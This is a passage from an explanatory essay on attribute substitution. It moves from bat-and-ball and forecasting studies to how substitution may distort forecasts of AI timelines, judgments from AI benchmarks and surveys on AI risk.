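The most studied example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball. Most say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) explained the error by substitution, arguing that people treat "the bat costs $1 more than the ball" as "the bat costs $1". This explanation fits Kahneman's later talk of easier questions better than the 2002 definition, because people are still judging the ball's price, not another property of it.

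Kahneman calls substitution a silent process. If so, people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem should be as confident as they are about a similar problem that states the price of one of the items. De Neys and his colleagues found that they were less confident. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) describes the finding as evidence that people give the intuitive answer despite some awareness that it is questionable. The process therefore does not seem to be completely silent, but this does not show that people notice the substitution. They may only sense that something is wrong without knowing what.

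Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 people, mainly on the bat-and-ball problem. According to Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, one of their experiments suggests that most people get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and that people often know they did this. When the researchers told online participants that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half gave the same answer again. Many people kept their answer even when simple arithmetic contradicted it, especially if it was approximately correct.

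This is a problem for Kahneman's view that people correct or abandon a substituted answer once they notice the discrepancy. He could reply that knowing an answer is wrong is different from knowing that one has answered the wrong question. Someone who still reads the sentence as "the bat costs $1" will get 10 cents however often they check. That reply works less well for people who have seen the arithmetic and still keep their answer. Meyer and Frederick doubt that the bat-and-ball problem illustrates the two systems as well as its many citations suggest.

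There is also little evidence that people who get the problem wrong are saving effort. Stupple and colleagues timed 391 undergraduates on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of the bat-and-ball problem and two similar puzzles. If wrong answers come from an unwillingness to think, people who take longer should do better. Time and accuracy were only weakly correlated, and on two of the three puzzles the researchers did not find the expected difference in time between correct answers and tempting wrong ones. They suggest that some people try hard but lack the mathematical skill, while others have the skill and answer quickly. Some may also spend their time justifying their first answer. These results count more against effort-saving than against substitution, because a person can misread a question and then work on it for a long time.

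### Exact errors

Another explanation starts from the fact that nearly everyone who gets the problem wrong gives the same wrong answer. It draws on the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued more than 60 years ago that intuition and calculation lead to different patterns of error. People who judge a size by eye are usually a little off, so their errors form a bell curve, whereas people who calculate it are usually exactly right but occasionally make a large error by using the wrong rule.

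Sundh, Collsiöö and colleagues (2020), in *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, turned this into a model. If *g*(*x*) is the answer that a certain rule gives for information *x*, then a person's answer *y* is

- *g*(*x*) plus random error, with probability λ
- exactly *g*(*x*), with probability 1 − λ

A λ near 1 indicates intuition in Brunswik's sense, and one near 0 indicates calculation. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (Sundh, Millroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people judged areas. The median λ was .05 when they had a triangle's base and height as numbers, .86 when they saw the triangle and .92 when they saw an irregular blob.

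Looking at the pattern of errors can change what researchers conclude about a person. In another experiment, one participant said how much they would pay for each of 32 lotteries. Twenty-five of the answers were exactly the lottery's expected value, and the other seven were far off. An ordinary regression, which assumes that every answer contains some error, estimated that this person multiplied expected values by about 1.6.

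In two published experiments on the bat-and-ball problem, 60.1% and 62.6% of people answered 10 cents, and 33.3% and 33.6% answered 5 cents. Hardly anyone gave another answer. If people had been guessing from a rough impression, we would expect some answers of 8, 12 or 15 cents. Sundh and colleagues conclude that both groups calculated, with one group solving *x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and the other solving *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10. One of the data sets also contained two answers of 210 cents, which people would get by adding the two numbers in the problem.

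But someone who solves *x* + 1.00 = 1.10 has solved an easier problem than the one posed, as De Neys and his colleagues proposed. The two explanations differ mainly on what counts as "intuitive". Kahneman uses the word for thinking that is fast and automatic, and a practiced subtraction can be both and still be exact. Exact answers can also come from rounding. When people judged the drawn triangle, they rounded its sides to whole centimeters, so some rough estimates came out exactly right. The data make it unlikely that people convert a vague impression of cheapness into a price by intensity matching, but they do not show whether people notice that they have solved the wrong equation.

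### Bringing the target to mind

If people substitute because the target attribute does not come to mind, reminding them of it should reduce the error. Reminding them of the heuristic attribute should make no difference, because they are already thinking of it. Lee (2019) tested both predictions in *An indirect debiasing method*.

In the first experiment, 84 business students could enter a $50 lottery if they drew a red jelly bean from one of two trays. One tray held 1 red bean among 10, and the other held 9 among 100. The first gave a better chance (10% against 9%), but the second had more red beans. Before choosing, the students did a computer task, during which half of them were shown words such as "probability", "ratio" and "odds" for 20 milliseconds. Of this half, 24% chose the worse tray, compared with 45% of the others. In the second experiment, 11% of students chose the worse tray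 after words about probability, 44% after no words and 42% after words such as "number" and "many".

In a third experiment, students estimated the probability that someone was a professor. The person came from a sample with 17.6% professors, and the description fit the stereotype of one. Words about probability brought the estimates closer to 17.6%, but not when students had to remember a nine-digit number while answering. Apparently students needed spare attention to use the target attribute, even when it had come to mind.

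These results match the theory well, but the groups were small. The 11% in the second experiment was 3 students out of 27, and the 44% was 14 out of 32, after Lee excluded nine students who had failed a question about probability. Including them changes the 11% to 16%. Only 24 students saw the words about number, which is too few to establish that such words have no effect. The mood effects that later failed to replicate also came from small samples. The word "odds" may simply have reminded students of a rule they had learned, which could help them whatever the cause of the error.

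A lower estimate in the third experiment is also not necessarily better. The students who saw the words and had only a two-digit number to remember gave an average estimate of 51%. By Bayes' rule, that would be correct if the description fit professors about five times as often as it fit other people.

### Comparing rival models

None of these experiments compares substitution with a detailed model of another process that could produce the same answers. Nilsson, Juslin and Olsson (2008) made such a comparison for representativeness. In one model, people judge a case by its similarity to a category's prototype, as Kahneman and Frederick had proposed. In the other, they judge it by its similarity to individual category members they remember. The second model fit the data better, so people may make the errors typical of representativeness without thinking of a prototype.

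A model that fits people's answers well can also mislead researchers about how people reached those answers. Sundh and colleagues describe a reanalysis of experiments in which people learned to judge new cases from examples. The pattern of errors suggested that many people had simply memorized the examples. A model based on memory for examples had fit the answers well, and researchers usually took this to mean that people were making rough judgments of similarity.

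Researchers who claim substitution should therefore name the substitute before anyone sees the answers, and measure it separately. The measurements should predict people's answers better than rival models do, including models in which people reason sensibly from the evidence or apply the wrong rule. In the hiring example, one group could watch recordings of the interviews and rate only how well each applicant talks. The researcher would compare these ratings with the forecasts of success from a panel that has also seen the applicants' work records, using some applicants whose records are much better or worse than their interviews. Substitution is a good explanation if the panel's forecasts still follow the ratings, but if they follow the records, the panel was answering the right question.

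## Substitution in forecasting and in judgments about AI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call attribute substitution a *bait and switch* in *Superforecasting*, their 2015 book about people who predict world events unusually well. Many of their cases come from real forecasts and political debates, where people have more knowledge and time than in a typical psychology experiment, but where it is harder to establish what anyone was thinking.

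### Reasonable or correct

In 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It is easy to answer whether the conclusion was correct, but to decide whether it was reasonable, we have to work out what the analysts knew at the time and ignore everything that came out later, which even historians find difficult. In a passage reproduced in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, Tetlock and Gardner agree with Robert Jervis, who studied the case, that the conclusion was reasonable but wrong. Jervis thought the analysts should have been less certain. They wrote that Baghdad "has" such weapons, and Tetlock and Gardner suggest that an estimate of 60% or 70% might not have persuaded everyone in Congress to support an invasion. People who only ask whether the agencies were right will miss this overconfidence, which would have been the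 same if the weapons had existed.

The outcome is still some evidence of how good the judgment was. Suppose careful analysts get such questions wrong 30% of the time and careless ones 60%. One wrong answer then doubles the odds that the analysts who gave it were careless, but does not prove it.

In another case, forecasters had to estimate whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, years after his death. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a series of talks to a small audience, Tetlock (2015) recalls that some people with strong views treated this as a question about whether Israel had killed him. They were sure it had not, so they answered no. But polonium could have reached the body in several ways, and the best forecasters considered them all. The investigators did find evidence of polonium, though this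 does not mean that Israel put it there.

This is Tetlock's interpretation of what those forecasters were thinking. Some of them may have understood the question but believed that no one else was likely to have poisoned Arafat. They would then have given the same low estimate because of a mistaken assumption, not because they had answered a different question.

Tetlock gives further examples in the closing session, also published by Edge. People may mistake a good story for an accurate forecast. For instance, a flood that kills at least 1,000 people in North America is more probable than such a flood caused by an earthquake and a dam collapse, but the second is easier to picture. People watching a political debate may also ask which side they trust more to know the answer, instead of whether their side knows it.

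### Knowingly using a proxy

It can be sensible to judge one thing by another. Tetlock asks who is likely to be the better forecaster, the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman or Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska. Friedman is the tempting choice because he is famous and writes well. Tetlock considers the defense that someone who does not know Friedman's forecasting record might bet that fame and writing skill go along with forecasting skill.

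That person is using a *proxy*, a property that someone knowingly treats as evidence about another property. This is ordinary inference, though it can be poor. Tetlock says the ability to explain events well is only weakly correlated with the ability to predict them. Flack did superbly on hundreds of questions in a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence community, while Friedman's predictions are too vague to score. Someone who chose fame as a proxy can take these facts into account and change their answer, but someone who substituted fame without noticing has no reason to look for them. Both would start by naming Friedman, so we cannot tell from their answers alone which of them substituted.

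### Three months or six

The clearest experiment on substitution in forecasting tests whether forecasters consider how much time a question covers. In early 2012, there were good arguments both for and against the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. It had well-armed supporters and powerful allies in the region, but soldiers were defecting in large numbers and the fighting had reached the capital. Someone who finds the two sides about equally strong might put the chance of its fall at 50% without considering how long it has to survive. Kahneman predicted that forecasters would do this, much as people offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

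Barbara Mellers, who ran the research with Tetlock, tested the prediction on ordinary forecasters and on superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes superforecasters as the top 2% of the project's volunteers each year. Some people in each group estimated the chance that Assad would fall within three months, and others estimated the chance within six.

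| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% |

The ordinary forecasters' averages imply that if Assad survived the first three months, his chance of falling in the next three was only (41 − 40)/(100 − 40), or about 2%. There is no obvious reason for the danger to drop so suddenly from 40%. The superforecasters' averages imply a chance of (24 − 15)/(100 − 15), or about 11%, which is much closer to their 15% for the first three months. Their averages were this consistent even though each superforecaster saw only one version of the question.

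The Assad question is an extreme example. On Mellers's other questions, ordinary forecasters took some account of the time allowed, though too little. Kahneman named the substitute in advance, which makes this better evidence than an explanation after the fact. But the experiment varied only the time allowed and didn't include separate ratings of how strong the arguments seemed, so it is stronger evidence that people neglected time than it is of what they used instead.

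### What helps

One remedy is to read the question's exact wording. A supplement by Moore, Swift and colleagues lists the tournament's questions, including whether the six-party talks with North Korea would "formally resume in 2011". A forecaster who thinks only about whether relations are improving could miss that an informal meeting, or a formal one in January 2012, would not count.

Forecasters can also split a question into parts. For the Arafat question, they would estimate the chance of each way polonium could have reached the body, and then the chance that a test could still detect it years later. Even a forecaster who is certain that Israel was not involved has to consider the other ways it could have got there.

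A third remedy is to start from the base rate in similar cases. Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, superforecasters mostly put the chance of a vote to leave the United Kingdom at about 15%, while London bookmakers put it close to even. Tetlock thinks the superforecasters did better partly because they knew that voters tend to become more cautious just before such referendums, as they had in Quebec.

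There is some evidence that people can learn these habits. The tournament's training, which took about an hour, warned forecasters about common biases and gave them simple rules, especially to look for comparable cases. Tetlock says it improved their probability estimates by about 10% over the following year. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which draws on more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people, also lists training among the main predictors of accuracy, along with intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness and working in a team. Still, Tetlock doubts that training matters most in the long run, and compares forecasting to riding a bicycle, which people don't learn from a lecture on mechanics.

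Looking for comparable cases could improve a forecast whatever was wrong with it, so this evidence does not show that the improvement came from avoiding substitution. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* says the prevailing theory in 2015 was that superforecasters succeeded by overcoming bias. Tetlock, Mellers and others later developed a statistical model and used it to attribute more of that success to reduced noise, or less random variation in people's judgments. If they are right, avoiding substitution can explain less of the improvement.

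### When advanced AI will arrive

These remedies are harder to apply to AI. The tournament covered events up to about a year away, and Tetlock says that in his earlier tournaments hardly anyone did much better than chance when forecasting about five years ahead. Forecasts about AI often extend further than that, and it is unclear which past events are comparable.

Authors have alleged substitution in both directions. In a 2017 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that researchers who think human-level AI is decades away often judge by how hard it seems to build with the tools they know. Future researchers will have better tools, so this would make forecasts too late. Some forecasts have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14%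 of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the set soon after the survey closed. But experts could also make this error in other ways, such as by extending a past trend that then sped up.

Forecasters can also go by how impressive a new model feels, which could make their forecasts too early. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that such an impression influenced their forecast of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their forecasting model uses the *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but he lowered this to one year because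 of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a model from Anthropic.

Lowering the requirement from three years to one would by itself bring the date forward by about half a year. Kokotajlo thought the time horizon was doubling every four months, and at a steady rate it takes 4 × log₂3, or about 6.3 months, to grow from one year to three. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly for other reasons, such as faster measured progress. Kokotajlo was aware of the substitution, since he named the impression and used it to change one number in a model. But he still had to convert the impression into a length of time, and it is not obvious why being impressed should mean one year and not two.

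### Benchmark scores and real work

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Benchmark scores are easy to find and compare, so they are a natural substitute for judging whether AI can do a certain job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index.

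*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. It also gives reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. Many benchmarks include only tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the test, and benchmark designers often want to compare new models with older ones rather than with people. Epoch's tasks come from a single organization, so another employer might get different results. The comparison shows that people would make mistakes if they used the index to judge how well AI does real work, but it doesn't show how many people use it that way.

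Many forecasters use such measures knowingly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that their reliance on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They do not know what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's engineers, or whether any would be. They therefore added other measures, including how much AI speeds up the engineers' work. They estimate how long this gain in speed takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. One doubling would make them twice as fast, and a second would make them three times as fast.

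By November, the speed of research at one company had become important evidence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Their forecast depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate, but critics can see that and argue about it.

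Two forecasters can make the same predictions about a proxy, such as benchmark scores, and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about how much the proxy matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in a forecasting survey as people who expected it later.

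### How survey wording changes the date

The clearest evidence that wording affects AI forecasts comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Some participants estimated when unaided AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts for the two questions were very different.

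| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both definitions concern what machines could do rather than whether employers use them. Perhaps "tasks" made people think of things AI already does well, while "occupations" made them think of particular jobs, such as surgery, that are hard to imagine without people. That would fit attribute substitution, but the survey compared wordings and did not measure what came to people's minds.

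*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports the gap, but describes the first milestone as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a long wait between the two milestones would be reasonable. A reader who saw only this description would not notice the inconsistency.

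AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers to both questions and expresses moderate confidence that this is an improvement. Combining them makes sense if both groups were trying to predict much the same thing, but less if they understood the questions differently.

More precise definitions do not remove the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that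 this happens, the experts' median date was 2050.

The institute's heading gives this as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which leaves out the assumption. Multiplying the figures gives a chance of about .8 × .5, or 40%, that it happens by 2050. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from a group do not multiply exactly.)

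The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier confused two other questions. Experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23%. Whatever the experts themselves were thinking, the switch happened in the institute's report, which gave this figure as the probability of the scenario. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario could also be certain that most will not. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

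### How dangerous AI is

Predicting when AI will reach human level does not answer when it will become dangerous. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts argues that AI could kill everyone before it can do every task or every job, so forecasts of those milestones are of little use for predicting the danger. Someone who believes that danger depends on broad human-level ability could reasonably disagree, but they would need to defend that belief.

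When people judge the probability of an existential disaster, meaning human extinction or something similarly permanent, they might answer one of many easier questions instead. Yudkowsky discussed several of these substitutions in a 2008 chapter on biases and global risks. A detailed story of disaster can seem more probable than a vague one, and people may judge a technology's risk by their general feeling about it. But they may also underestimate the risk of extinction because they have only experienced smaller disasters. Knowing that people substitute therefore does not tell us whether their estimates are too high or too low.

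Converting a feeling about extinction into a number is also difficult. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", it was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Jurors have a similar problem with punitive damages, where a strong feeling does not determine a sum, but the survey does not show that people started from a feeling.

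Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience of an event at Harvard University with the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. The researchers' average was 16.2% and their median 5%. The audience may have been more frightened, but people who were already worried were also more likely to attend. The audience also answered more than two years later, after much progress in AI, and their question had slightly different wording and answer ranges.

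Polls about whether AI should slow down measure views about policy, not estimates of risk. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes five differently worded US polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% might want to stop, while someone who puts it at 20% might think that a slowdown would make things worse.

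People may also judge the effect of AI on the economy by its effect on their own job. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. The pattern held among both US workers in general and Anthropic staff, even though the staff expected much faster progress. But a person's own job is evidence about what AI can do, so the correlation could come from sensible inference rather than substitution.

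It is therefore plausible that people substitute dread, vividness or trust in a speaker for probability when they judge AI, but these surveys do not test this. Researchers could test it by varying how frightening a description of a risk is separately from the strength of the evidence for that risk, then checking whether people's estimates change with the description or with the evidence.
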